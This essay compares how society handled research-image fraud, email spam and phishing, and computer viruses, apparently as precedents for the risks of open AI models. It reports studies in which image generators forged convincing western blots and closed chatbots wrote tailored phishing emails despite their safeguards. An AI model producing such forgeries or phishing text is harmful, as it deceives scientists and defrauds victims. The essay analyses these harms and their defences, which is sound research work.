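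The Hwang case was a notorious stem-cell fraud in the journal Science. Rossner adjusted the tones of one figure in Photoshop and showed that two images, supposedly of different cell lines, were identical. An editor at Science maintained that no image check would have exposed such pervasive fabrication. Rossner claimed only that the duplicate would have led the editors to start asking questions, and accepted that the authors might have passed it off as a clerical error.

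### How common the problem was

The journal's own figures covered only one publication. *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) surveyed 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. All the papers contained the phrase "Western blot", but the survey also covered micrographs and other photographs. Elisabeth Bik checked every paper by eye. When she suspected a problem, she adjusted the colours in her computer's ordinary image viewer. Her two co-authors then reviewed each suspect figure independently, and a paper counted as having a problem only if all three agreed.

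Bik and her colleagues found inappropriate duplication in 782 papers, or 3.8 percent. In 230 of these, the same image appeared twice for different experiments, which can easily be an honest mistake. In 356, someone had shifted, rotated or flipped the duplicate. The other 196 contained altered images, for example with copied bands or cells. They thought the last two kinds were more likely to be deliberate, since they take some effort, but could not establish intent. Nearly 40 percent of the authors whose other work they checked had published at least one more paper with a similar problem.

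The share stayed below 2 percent from 1995 to 2002, jumped to 3.6 percent in 2003 and then remained near or above 4 percent. Photoshop had been on sale since 1990, so its release alone can't explain the timing. Bik and colleagues suggest that editing software had become more widely used, that authors were now preparing figures without professional photographers, and that competition had grown. They also suggest that low resolution might hide manipulation in older papers. Allegations before the US Office of Research Integrity suggest an earlier rise. Contested images featured in 2.5 percent of them in 1989–90 and in nearly 26 percent by 2001, according to Pearson.

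The International Journal of Oncology had problems in 12.4 percent of its papers, and the Journal of Cell Biology in 0.3 percent. This difference is the best evidence that paying someone to check images works, though it does not come from a controlled experiment. Some journals' papers contain more images than others, and authors with something to hide may avoid a journal that checks. But these factors alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than fortyfold. Molecular and Cellular Biology, which had published an early warning about software, had problems in 6.1 percent of the papers in a later assessment.

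The true rate of unreliable data was probably higher than 3.8 percent. Bik and her colleagues compared images only within a single paper, so they could not catch an image taken from another paper. They did not examine graphs or tables, and they left out spliced lanes and cleaned-up backgrounds, which the Journal of Cell Biology would have rejected. They also had no way to count what they missed. Most importantly, their method could not detect a fabricated image that contained no duplication.

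### Volunteers, paper mills and software

Correcting a bad image takes further work after someone finds it. *Analysis and correction of inappropriate image duplication*, a 2018 study by Bik and others, examined papers with duplicated images in Molecular and Cellular Biology. The journal's staff spent about six hours on each case found after publication, compared with 30 minutes on each one caught beforehand. The journal retracted about a tenth of the affected papers. If that proportion held elsewhere, as many as 35,000 papers would be candidates for retraction.

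Volunteers do much of the searching for altered images in published papers. They post their findings on PubPeer, a website for comments on papers, but they can't make an author produce data or a journal act. One volunteer, who has reported problems in thousands of papers, had to spend a lot of their own money dealing with legal threats. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (2025) found problems in 40 percent of the papers it examined on one type of stroke, and found that publishers had corrected few of them. That field is troubled, so its rate is not an estimate for science as a whole.

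Paper mills, which fabricate papers and sell them to researchers who need publications, made the job harder. *A new chapter for a better Bioscience Reports* (2021) mentions one that investigators nicknamed the "tadpole" mill because of the shape of the bands in its blots. A mill can reuse one set of images in many papers under different names, and someone who reads only one of the papers can't notice the reuse. The Journal of Cellular Biochemistry's retraction of a 2019 study on diabetic rats became known in November 2026. The study's blots also appeared in 23 papers by other groups, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Electrophoresis porn’* (2026).

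Software can compare a new image with millions of old ones, but it took a long time to become useful. In a 2008 test, a commercial screening service detected only 10 of 22 images that people had already found to be manipulated. The American Society for Microbiology tried a newer program, Imagetwin, on all 15 of its journals for a year from March 2023. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) reports 248 manuscripts with duplicated images. Staff confirmed each match by eye and with Photoshop, and editors revoked six acceptances. Most of the duplications were mistakes, such as a placeholder that nobody had replaced.

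Chaturvedi and colleagues found duplication in 248 of the 2,627 manuscripts they screened, or 9.4 percent. They conclude that duplication has not become more common since the 2016 survey, but they base this on 248 being 3.9 percent of all 6,416 manuscripts the society accepted. The 9.4 percent figure is the fairer comparison, since Bik and her co-authors also looked only at papers likely to contain such images. It does not prove that misconduct has risen, because the software also searches other publications and may detect more than a person does.

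The same weakness turned up at the companies that supply antibodies for western blots. They publish sample blots to show that their products work. In *At least 15 companies are selling antibodies using faked validation data*, Richardson (2026) collected 18,943 apparently manipulated images from 15 sellers. Many were found because supposedly different blots had identical background noise. One seller, Abcam, said that scientists review every such image before it goes online (Li Huiyu, China Science Daily, 2026). The antibodies may still work, but buyers can't tell from the images.

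### AI-generated images

In 2005 Rossner told Pearson it was fortunate that most young researchers were "not that good in Photoshop yet." With an AI image generator, a researcher can fake an image without that skill and without copying a band. Each generated image is new, so Imagetwin has no earlier picture to match it with, and a volunteer has no repeated specks to find.

In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts could spot AI-altered images. They took 52 genuine images from published studies, some of blots and some of tumours grown in animals. In April 2026 they asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 to keep the look of each image but reverse its result, and usually had a convincing version after five to ten attempts. They then showed the genuine and altered images to 24 researchers who regularly review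 papers containing such images. The reviewers were right 50.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing. They identified 38.5 percent of the altered images and mistook the same share of the genuine ones for altered.

Luo and colleagues discarded the failed forgeries, as a real forger would, so the experiment measures how well reviewers detect a forger's best work. Like most peer reviewers, the reviewers in the experiment had no forensic training. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) cites a similar result for microscope images of materials, in which 250 scientists distinguished real images from AI-generated ones only 40 to 51 percent of the time.

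Automated detectors did somewhat better. The best of the three that Luo and colleagues tried scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is too weak to support an accusation, because most submitted images are presumably genuine. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested a detector that flagged 96 percent of AI-generated blots but also 46 percent of real ones. If 10 blots in every 1,000 were fake, it would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 450 genuine ones. Detectors trained on scientific figures may do better. Most existing tests use portraits, scenery and everyday objects, according to *SciFigDetect* (2026).

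The forgeries in both blot studies came from OpenAI's closed models, so this harm does not depend on open weights. If the developers of closed image generators began to refuse requests for fake blots, forgers could switch to open ones, and the marginal risk from open generators would grow.

Some checks don't depend on finding duplicated images. Sholto David, a volunteer investigator, listed 20 common laboratory cell lines that lack a working gene for a particular protein, then searched for papers reporting that protein in those cells. He found 221, as Wen Lele reported in China Science Daily (2026). Some may be the work of paper mills, while others may result from contaminated cells or an antibody that attached to the wrong protein. Readers of another paper noticed that the ruler in its photographs had 12 divisions to the centimetre and suspected AI. The authors' hospital was investigating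 in November 2026, and nobody had established how the pictures were made, according to Xiong Lixin and Feng Haoni's report in Beijing News (2026). Forgers who know the biology and check details such as rulers can avoid both kinds of mistake.

Luo and colleagues therefore want journals to require the original, uncropped images and to inspect the data that a camera stores with each file. The Journal of Clinical Investigation already compares every blot with an uncropped version from the authors. Such checks make forgery more laborious, though an image generator might eventually produce a plausible original too. Volunteers can't enforce such a requirement because they have no power to demand an author's files. Journals, employers and funders have that power, but they would have to pay people to exercise it.

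## Email spam

Email providers screen for spam (unsolicited bulk messages) automatically, whereas editors have to examine photographs and blots more or less one at a time. Spam still made up about 45 percent of the world's email in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky, but most people see very little of it. Society managed this without having to take email or bulk-mailing software away from the public, which makes spam one of the better precedents for the view that society will adapt to open models.

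### How spam came to outnumber other email

In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, who marketed computers for Digital Equipment Corporation, advertised a new model on ARPANET, the US government network from which the internet grew. He wanted to invite every user on the west coast to a demonstration. Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* reproduces the message, including the addresses that overflowed into its text because the mail program accepted only 320. The agency that ran ARPANET called the advertisement a "flagrant violation" of its rule that the network was for government business, and complained to Thuerk's boss. Templeton thinks the angry reaction probably kept spam away for years. But the reaction could work only because one agency decided who used the network, which is closer to restricting a technology than to adapting to it.

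In April 1994 two lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their immigration services in more than 6,000 discussion groups on Usenet, a system of public message boards. According to *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019), the episode helped to popularise the word "spam". Angry users sent many complaints to the lawyers' internet provider, and it closed their account. But Canter and Siegel said they had gained $100,000 of business, and they wrote a book on how to do the same.

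Spam appealed to advertisers because a million emails cost almost nothing to send. Brightmail, a filtering company, reported that spam passed half of all email in 2003. In January 2004 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, told the World Economic Forum that spam would be solved within two years. He wanted senders either to put up a small sum that they would lose if the recipient rejected the message, or to run a calculation that would tie up their computers for a few seconds. Neither idea caught on, and by 2010 spam was about 89 percent of email, according to the security company Symantec. By then filters were catching most of it, so Gates was much less wrong about what users would see than about the volume of spam.

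### Blocking the machines that send spam

The simplest filter checks where a message comes from and ignores its content. When one mail server contacts another, the receiving server can see the sender's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. It looks up the number in a blocklist of known spam sources and refuses the message if it finds a match. Blocklist operators find new sources with spamtraps, which are email addresses that no real person uses, so anything sent to them is almost certainly spam.

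Spammers responded by sending their mail through other people's computers. They infected thousands of machines with malicious software and controlled them together as a "botnet", so each message came from an address with no record of sending spam.

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) studied spam from inside a botnet called Storm. Storm's operators sent their orders through intermediate machines, so the researchers ran eight of these machines and read the orders. Of 40,864 infected computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81 percent appeared on a leading blocklist. Most of these were already listed when the researchers first saw them receive orders to send spam. Of those listed later, half were added within an hour and a half.

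A blocklist protects only the organisations that use one. Many small mail domains accepted Storm's messages just as readily after the sender appeared on the blocklist as they had before. Each received little of the spam, but together they had many users.

### Filtering by wording

Paul Graham, a programmer, thought that blocking machines was the wrong approach because spammers could get round any barrier except one, which was that they had to deliver a sales pitch. At first he wrote rules by hand. Rejecting every message that contained the word "click" would have caught 80 percent of his spam, but also 1.2 percent of his genuine mail, and stricter rules blocked still more genuine mail. So he had a program work out the rules from examples, a method described by Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*. It has three steps:

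1. Take about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 genuine ones, and count how often each word occurs in each pile. The count includes the headers, the technical lines that record where a message came from and how it travelled.
2. Give each word a spam probability. If a word occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* genuine ones, its probability is (b/B) ÷ (b/B + 2g/G), kept between 0.01 and 0.99. The 2 makes the filter more reluctant to block genuine mail.
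3. When a new message arrives, pick the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5, and combine them.

For three words with probabilities *p*, *q* and *r*, the combined probability that the message is spam is

pqr ÷ [pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r)].

In Graham's mail, "madam" and "promotion" each scored 0.99, while "shortest", which rarely appeared in spam, scored 0.0472. For a message with these three words, the first product is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.0472 ≈ 0.0463 and the second is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9528 ≈ 0.0001. The result is about 0.998, well above the 0.9 threshold at which Graham's filter blocked a message. If the sender had written "sorry" (0.0822) instead of "promotion", the products would be about 0.0038 and 0.0087, the result would be 0.31, and the message would get through. All four words come from a real spam message, which scored 0.9027 with its other eleven words included,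 just above the threshold.

The method is called Bayesian filtering, after the rule of probability behind the formula. The formula treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and assumes that a message is as likely to be spam as not before its words are considered. Neither assumption is quite true, but this seldom mattered because few messages scored near the middle. In tests on Graham's own mailbox, which had an unusual number of messages about programming languages, his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no genuine ones. He was not the first to try the idea, and *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) credits two papers from 1998.

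The filter could also handle some evasions. A spammer who disguised a rude word by misspelling it gave the filter better evidence, because the misspelling appeared only in spam. Graham reasoned that to beat the filter, spammers would have to make their messages indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail and disguise the headers too. He expected future spam to be a short, neutral note asking the recipient to look at a link. He thought such a bland message would sell very little. That is probably true of messages selling pills, but a fake invoice can probably still work when its wording is bland.

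### Checking who the sender is

Email's original design let senders put any address in the "From" line. Engineers have since added three checks. Each relies on records that the owner of a domain (such as example.com) publishes for other mail servers to look up.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the sending server is on the list. But SPF checks a return address that recipients normally don't see, and it often fails when somebody forwards a genuine message through another server.

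In DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server computes a digital signature from the message and a secret key. The receiving server checks it with the matching public key in the domain's records. If anyone has changed the signed parts of the message on the way, the check fails.

A fraudster can pass SPF and DKIM with their own domain while showing a bank's address in the "From" line. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) therefore requires the domain in the "From" line to match one that has passed SPF or DKIM. The owner of the "From" domain also publishes a policy on whether receiving servers should deliver messages that fail, put them in the spam folder or refuse them.

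These checks establish which domain sent a message, but not whether the sender is honest. A criminal can register a lookalike domain, perhaps with the figure 1 in place of the letter l, and send messages from it that pass every check. Someone who has broken into a supplier's real mailbox can do the same.

### The advantage of large providers

Graham wanted each user to have a filter trained on their own mail, so that spammers could not tune a message to beat all the filters at once. Most people instead ended up using the filter of one of a few large email providers, such as Google, Microsoft or Yahoo.

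A large email provider can see patterns across accounts that no individual user can. If a thousand users report the same message, the provider can remove it from everyone else's inbox. It can also detect when a domain registered yesterday is sending email to a million people today. When the provider improves its filter, every customer benefits without doing anything, whereas a software patch has to be installed on each computer separately.

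Kanich and colleagues measured the result by adding their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists. Of every 100,000 pharmacy advertisements sent to these accounts, about 7 reached the inbox at Gmail, 2 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter in the team's own department let through about 130. The researchers warned against ranking the services on one campaign, but all three large providers did very well. In 2023 Google said that Gmail was blocking more than 99.9 percent of unwanted messages, nearly 15 billion a day.

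Leaving spam filtering to email providers has drawbacks. A few companies now largely decide whose email people receive. They keep their methods secret, partly to protect them from competitors and partly because, as Ferrara points out, spammers could use the details to escape detection. People who run their own mail servers can find that their messages land in recipients' spam folders, with no explanation and nobody to appeal to.

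### What spammers earned and what they cost everyone else

Hardly anyone buys from spam, so the business depends on sending enormous numbers of messages. To find out how many, Kanich and colleagues changed the links in some of Storm's messages so that they led to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. The copy recorded visitors but took no payment details. This is what became of the messages over 26 days in 2008:

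| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages that Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 |
| Visitors who reached the purchase page | 28 |

That is about one attempted purchase for every 12 million messages. All but one of the 28 were for male-enhancement products, and together they would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers had intercepted only about 1.5 percent of Storm's network, so they estimated that the whole campaign brought in about $7,000 a day on average, or $9,500 on active days. At the higher rate, a campaign that ran all year would bring in about $3.5 million. They stressed that this was a single campaign and that extrapolating from so few sales was risky.

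The profit margin looked thin. Hiring someone else to send the spam would have cost more than $25,000 at the going rate, about nine times what the messages could have earned. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves, and that a business like this might not survive if defences became much better. By this reasoning, a filter only has to stop enough messages to make the rest unprofitable.

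In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society therefore lost about $100 for every dollar they collected, and the true ratio must be higher because the estimate leaves out losses in other countries. Private spending on anti-spam technology has to continue for as long as spam does, and Rao and Reiley add that the cost would have been much greater without it.

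### Cutting off hosts and banks

Spammers also depend on other businesses. McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, housed the servers from which criminals controlled several of the largest botnets. The journalist Brian Krebs showed evidence of this to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and on 11 November 2008 they cut it off. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two thirds almost overnight. A few days later McColo briefly found another connection, and the operators of one botnet used it to move control of their network to servers elsewhere. By late March 2009 spam was back at its earlier level, according to Google's filtering service, Postini.

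The computers were still infected, and spammers could easily find a new host. Several of Kanich's co-authors looked for something spammers would find harder to replace. They bought pills, fake watches and counterfeit software from sites advertised in spam, and traced the card payments. Domain names cost as little as a dollar and there were thousands of hosting companies, but the 76 purchases for which they got payment details went through only 13 banks. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

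Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing spammers' bank accounts would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. But losing a bank hurts a spammer more than losing a domain. Banks commonly hold back a tenth of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months in case customers demand refunds. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that a seller whose account is closed can lose hundreds of thousands of dollars and spend weeks finding a replacement.

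The owners of counterfeited brands soon tested the idea. An investigator buys something from the site to learn which bank takes the money, then complains to Visa or MasterCard. The card network warns the bank, which must contest the complaint, stop such sales or pay escalating fines, as Krebs on Security (2012) explains. In June 2011, Visa also classed online pharmacies as high-risk and raised its fines.

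Microsoft began filing complaints in November 2011. Slides by Savage (2013) show that in the same month one seller of counterfeit software told its advertisers that its accounts had suddenly been frozen, and another closed its advertising programme because its bank had stopped working. McCoy and colleagues found that the complaints devastated card sales of counterfeit software. The pharmacies suffered less because the action against them was less careful. Still, some closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment.

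This success depended on people continuing to complain. The middlemen who processed payments for illegal sellers began to share lists of suspected investigators and to block their test purchases, according to McCoy (2016). BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* found that the card networks rarely used their power to shut out scammers, and a Visa executive testified that doing so wasn't worthwhile because a merchant could get round the ban.

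### What the CAN-SPAM Act added

Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003. According to ITIF's *The Continued Impact of Spam on the Digital Economy* (2013), it set the first federal standards for commercial email and provided a way to enforce them. Senders may not forge the origin of a message or use a deceptive subject line. They must include a postal address and a way to unsubscribe, and must honor unsubscribe requests within ten business days. But they may email anyone who has not objected, whereas European rules generally require consent first. The Act also overrode most stricter state laws, including one in California that was about to require consent, and gave recipients no right to sue.

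Spam kept growing for years after the Act took effect, which suggests the law had no large deterrent effect. Prosecutors did use it against some prolific spammers, and internet providers could sue under it. It probably most influenced identifiable companies with reputations to protect, which now let people unsubscribe. An anonymous botnet operator in another country could ignore it.

A year earlier, Graham had doubted that such laws would reduce the amount of spam. He thought they could still help filters, because software can easily recognise the standard text that law-abiding bulk mailers include.

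### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

Authentication spread slowly while it was optional. In February 2024, about twenty years after engineers first proposed SPF, Google and Yahoo made authentication compulsory for bulk senders. Anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click, and keep user spam reports below 0.3 percent of messages. Microsoft introduced similar requirements for its consumer mailboxes in 2025.

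Google reported that Gmail users received 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. Email providers achieved this by threatening to reject mail, and no legislation had worked as quickly. The drop shows that senders complied, but it doesn't establish that fraud fell. Google accepts a DMARC policy that asks receivers to deliver messages even when they fail the check, and spammers can authenticate a domain as easily as legitimate businesses can.

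The most expensive email fraud needs very few messages. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to send money to a new account. Between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian man took more than $100 million from Google and Facebook by sending invoices in the name of a hardware company that both did business with. Google paid despite having some of the best spam filters in the world. In 2024, the FBI received 21,442 complaints about such fraud, with losses of $2.77 billion, or about $129,000 per complaint. The total is nearly fourteen times what Rao and Reiley estimated that spammers and their merchants took in worldwide each year.

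### Phishing emails written by AI

Fraudsters have long known that personal messages work better than generic ones. In a 2006 experiment at Indiana University, described by Ferrara, 16 percent of people gave up their passwords when the request came from a stranger, and 72 percent when it seemed to come from a friend. Criminals used to tailor messages only when the likely reward was large, because they had to research each victim and write to them individually. A language model can do the research and the writing for thousands of people.

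Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues tested how well this works in a controlled study in 2024. They divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked a link in an email:

| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing message | 12 percent |
| Human experts | 54 percent |
| AI, with no human help | 54 percent |
| AI, with a person making corrections | 56 percent |

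The AI system first searched the web for information about each participant, and found accurate and useful material in 88 percent of cases. With only about 25 people per group, the study was too small to show whether the AI was slightly better or worse than the experts, but the gap between tailored and generic messages is too large to be due to chance. The AI made tailoring cheaper, and the researchers estimated that automation could make a large phishing campaign up to 50 times more profitable.

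Microsoft repeated the 54 and 12 percent figures in its 2025 *Digital Defense Report*, and many news stories then presented them as Microsoft's own measurements of real attacks. The figures come from volunteers who already had a message in front of them. Less personal messages get fewer clicks. When Reuters worked with Heiding in 2025 to send chatbot-written emails to 108 older volunteers, about 11 percent clicked.

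Criminals now use AI to write malicious emails. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda examined malicious emails that Barracuda had caught between 2022 and April 2025. By the end of that period, AI had written at least 51 percent of the spam but only about 14 percent of the business email compromise. The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer mistakes, but were no more urgent, so the senders seem to have been using AI to improve the wording of existing scams and test different versions against the filters. Barracuda caught all of these messages, so good prose alone isn't enough to get an email delivered, but the study can't show how many others got through.

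Better-written phishing emails defeat the old advice to look for spelling mistakes, and training people to be more careful in general may not be an effective replacement. Researchers sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,000 employees of UC San Diego's hospital system over eight months. Employees who received training fell for them at a rate less than two percentage points lower than those who did not.

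Other defences rely on things that a language model can't change by writing well:

| Defence | What it depends on | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based filters | Wording | Text that resembles ordinary mail |
| Advice to look for errors | Wording | Fluent text |
| Blocklists | Sending machine | A machine with a clean history |
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Sending domain | A lookalike domain or a hijacked mailbox |
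| Provider-wide monitoring | Volume and complaints | A few messages to chosen victims |
| Complaints to card networks | Card payments | Payment by bank transfer |
| Calling a known number before paying | A second channel | An employee who skips the call |

Bulk spam is still fairly easy to contain. AI can make every copy of an advertisement different, which makes it harder to use one user's complaint to identify the same spam in other inboxes, but the Storm botnet's software was already varying its messages in 2008. Spammers still need machines, domains and a way to get paid. Targeted fraud is harder to stop because it uses too few messages to stand out, often comes from a real account and takes payment by bank transfer.

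Providers can also use language models to check incoming mail for suspicious requests instead of suspicious words. In a small test by Heiding and colleagues, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97 percent of phishing emails without flagging any genuine ones.

So far, open weights have not added much to the danger from phishing. Heiding and colleagues wrote their phishing emails with two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose safeguards did not stop them. As with faked blots, the marginal risk from open models would grow if developers of closed models got better at catching misuse of this kind.

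Banks can sometimes recover the money if the victim reports the fraud quickly. In 2024 the FBI asked banks to stop payments in about 3,000 cases, and the banks froze $560 million of the $850 million at stake. Checking before paying, through a channel the sender does not control, is safer. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, received an email about a secret transaction and suspected phishing. The employee then joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and sent the fraudsters about $25 million.

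## Computer viruses and worms

Email providers could filter the Storm botnet's spam for all their customers at once. It was harder to protect computers from the malicious software (malware) that made them part of a botnet, because each computer had its own owner, who often did not know about the flaw that had let the malware in.

*A Failure to Learn from the Past* (Spafford, 2003) defines a virus as code that attaches itself to another program and runs only when that program runs. A worm is a complete program that runs by itself and sends working copies to other machines. A virus therefore usually spreads when somebody shares a disk or opens a file, while a worm can spread with no human help. Nobody can recall a virus or worm once it has been released, and the same is true of published model weights.

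### Viruses on floppy disks

Two brothers in Lahore, Pakistan, wrote one of the first PC viruses, Brain, in 1986. *Fighting Computer Viruses*, by Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, dates the first well-documented outbreak to October 1987, when Brain turned up on several dozen disks at the University of Delaware. Many PCs at the time started up from a floppy disk. Brain hid in the boot sector, the part of the disk that the computer reads first, and copied itself to other disks the user inserted. Other viruses attached themselves to program files.

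Peter Tippett, a virus researcher, predicted early on that viruses would multiply exponentially until they had infected about a fifth of all computers. In 1991 the market research firm Dataquest surveyed organisations with about 600,000 PCs between them, and 63 percent of the organisations had found a virus. The New York Times reported this as 63 percent of PC users. But an organisation with 100,000 PCs counted as affected if it had found a virus on one of them. Kephart and White (1992) estimated in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* that mistakes like this made the problem look about 1,000 times worse than it was.

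Kephart and White worked at IBM, which sold antivirus software and so had no commercial reason to play viruses down. They recorded incidents as they happened in a large, fixed group of business PCs, instead of asking people what they remembered. In the last quarter of 1991, about 0.1 percent of these PCs caught a virus from outside. The rate was rising, but much more slowly than the forecasts implied. It had increased 2.5-fold by the end of 1991, whereas extrapolating from the first three quarters of 1990, when incidents seemed to be doubling every 4.7 months, would have given a ninefold increase.

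*Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reports that by 1995 well-prepared organisations had seen about one virus incident per 1,000 PCs per quarter for several years. Programmers had written thousands of viruses by then, but fewer than 10 percent had caused an incident in IBM's sample, and ten viruses caused two thirds of the incidents.

### The Michelangelo scare

The Michelangelo virus first turned up in New Zealand in early 1991. If somebody started an infected PC on 6 March, the artist's birthday, the virus overwrote parts of the hard disk, making everything on it inaccessible. As 6 March 1992 approached, news agencies reported that it might strike as many as 5 million computers. The figure came from John McAfee, whose company sold antivirus software. According to Smith's *The Little Virus That Didn't*, McAfee later said he had given reporters a range of 50,000 to 5 million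 and told them to take their pick.

After the date passed, reporters could find only a few thousand affected computers worldwide, and a newspaper had reported 2,400 of those by mistake. McAfee later estimated that 10,000 had been affected, one five-hundredth of the number in the headlines. This estimate was hardly more reliable than the first, because he had counted the calls he received from victims and guessed that they were 5 percent of the total.

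The warnings about Michelangelo sent many people looking for viruses. Shops sold out of antivirus software, and in some places the queues went round the block. IBM's researchers had estimated before 6 March that Michelangelo was uncommon, and the search confirmed it. In the two weeks before that date, when more people were looking for viruses than ever before, they found an older virus called Stoned about three times as often. White and colleagues had expected Michelangelo to destroy the data on about as many PCs that day as ordinary disk failures would. Some reporters and antivirus companies still said that the warnings had prevented a disaster.

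The search did remove many other infections, and reports fell for a few months before rising again. The public could react strongly to a threat, but the money and attention went mostly to the wrong virus.

### Why imperfect scanners were good enough

Most antivirus programs looked for signatures, which were short sequences of bytes copied from known viruses. A signature was typically 16 to 30 bytes long, while the virus could be several thousand. The scanner searched every file and boot sector for every signature on its list. A harmless program is very unlikely to contain a given 16-byte sequence by chance, because there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible ones, but real programs are not random and often share stretches of code. IBM therefore measured how often short byte sequences occurred in legitimate software, then had a program pick the part of each new virus least likely to appear there.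 Virus writers often reused old code, so one well-chosen signature could catch dozens of related viruses. By 1997 the best scanners could check 10,000 programs for 10,000 signatures in under ten minutes.

A scanner of this kind misses a new virus until somebody has analysed it and users have updated their lists. No better design could remove the problem altogether. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can correctly sort all possible programs into viruses and non-viruses. The proof has four steps:

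1. Suppose that a perfect detector, D, exists.
2. Write a program, P, that runs D on P itself. If D reports that P is a virus, P does nothing. If D reports that P is harmless, P infects other programs.
3. If D reports that P is a virus, P infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D reports that P is harmless, P infects other programs, so D is wrong again.
4. D therefore cannot be perfect, whatever method it uses.

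Cohen showed that watching what programs do has the same limit. He also pointed out that, despite this limit, somebody can write a detector for any particular virus, although somebody else can then write a virus that escapes it. A detector can also catch many viruses if its users accept that it will miss some and raise some false alarms.

Imperfect scanners worked because infections grow only if they spread faster than people clean them up. The IBM researchers borrowed a model of this from the study of disease:

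dI/dt = bI(1 − I) − dI

Here *I* is the share of computers infected, *b* is the infection rate and *d* is the cure rate. (The *d* in dI/dt is calculus notation for a rate of change, not the cure rate.) The first term represents new infections. It includes 1 − *I* because an infected computer can infect only a healthy one. The second term represents the computers that people clean, which can then catch the virus again.

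While *I* is small, it grows at a rate of about *b* − *d*. A virus can spread if *b* is greater than *d*, and dies out if *b* is less. The point where *b* = *d* is called the epidemic threshold. Above the threshold, the virus spreads until the two terms balance, at *I* = 1 − *d*/*b*.

Suppose that each infected PC infects another every two days (*b* = 0.5 per day), and that people take ten days on average to find and clean an infection (*d* = 0.1). The infected share at first doubles about every 1.7 days, and it levels off at 1 − 0.1/0.5, or 80 percent. If people share disks less often, so that an infected PC infects another only every 11 days (*b* ≈ 0.09), the virus dies out. Starting from 1 percent of PCs, the infected share falls to half a percent after about 65 days and keeps falling towards zero, even though the scanner can miss the virus for days at a time.

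IBM's sample shows the same effect. While the companies were first introducing antivirus measures, the average incident infected 3.4 PCs, and 12 percent infected more than five. Viruses kept arriving from outside, but in 1991, with the measures in place, the average incident infected 1.6 PCs, and only 2.5 percent infected more than five. Kephart and White attribute the improvement to a combination of scanners, users who knew whom to tell, and a central team that cleaned up quickly.

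The simple model fits the world as a whole less well. It predicts that a virus will either die out or, in most cases, infect a large share of all computers. Many viruses instead persisted for years at a low level. To settle at 0.1 percent in this model, a virus would need an infection rate only 0.1 percent higher than its cure rate, and it is hard to believe that many viruses came so close to the threshold by chance. (IBM counted new incidents per quarter rather than the share of PCs infected at any moment, so the comparison is rough.)

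One reason for the poor fit is that any computer in the model can infect any other, whereas people mostly swapped disks within small groups. Simulations with this kind of sharing gave slower growth and lower plateaus, though Kephart and colleagues found that they still did not fully explain the data. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, by Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, shows that uneven contact can also make an infection harder to eradicate than the average number of contacts suggests, because a few very well-connected machines catch it often and pass it on widely.

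Scanners also deserve less credit than might be expected for the decline of particular viruses. Even old scanners could detect all the common viruses, so if scanners had been the cause, all of these viruses should have declined, but only some did. Brain nearly vanished because PCs began to start from hard disks, which it could not infect. Stoned declined along with the 5.25-inch disk. Viruses in program files became rare after 1992 because they tended to make Windows 3.1 crash, which forced users to remove them even if they didn't know a virus was to blame. White and colleagues concluded, against their employer's interest, that changes in computing had mattered more worldwide than antivirus software. Nobody had made those changes to stop viruses, so the resulting declines were lucky and are not evidence that society adapted.

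### Documents and email

The next change in computing, the use of macros in Microsoft Word documents, helped viruses spread. Macros are small programs that automate tasks such as typing a long phrase. In 1995 a virus called Concept began to spread as a macro, and within about two years it was the most common virus in the world. Office workers exchanged documents far more often than programs, which raised the infection rate. Macro viruses could also move between PCs and Macintoshes, because Word ran on both.

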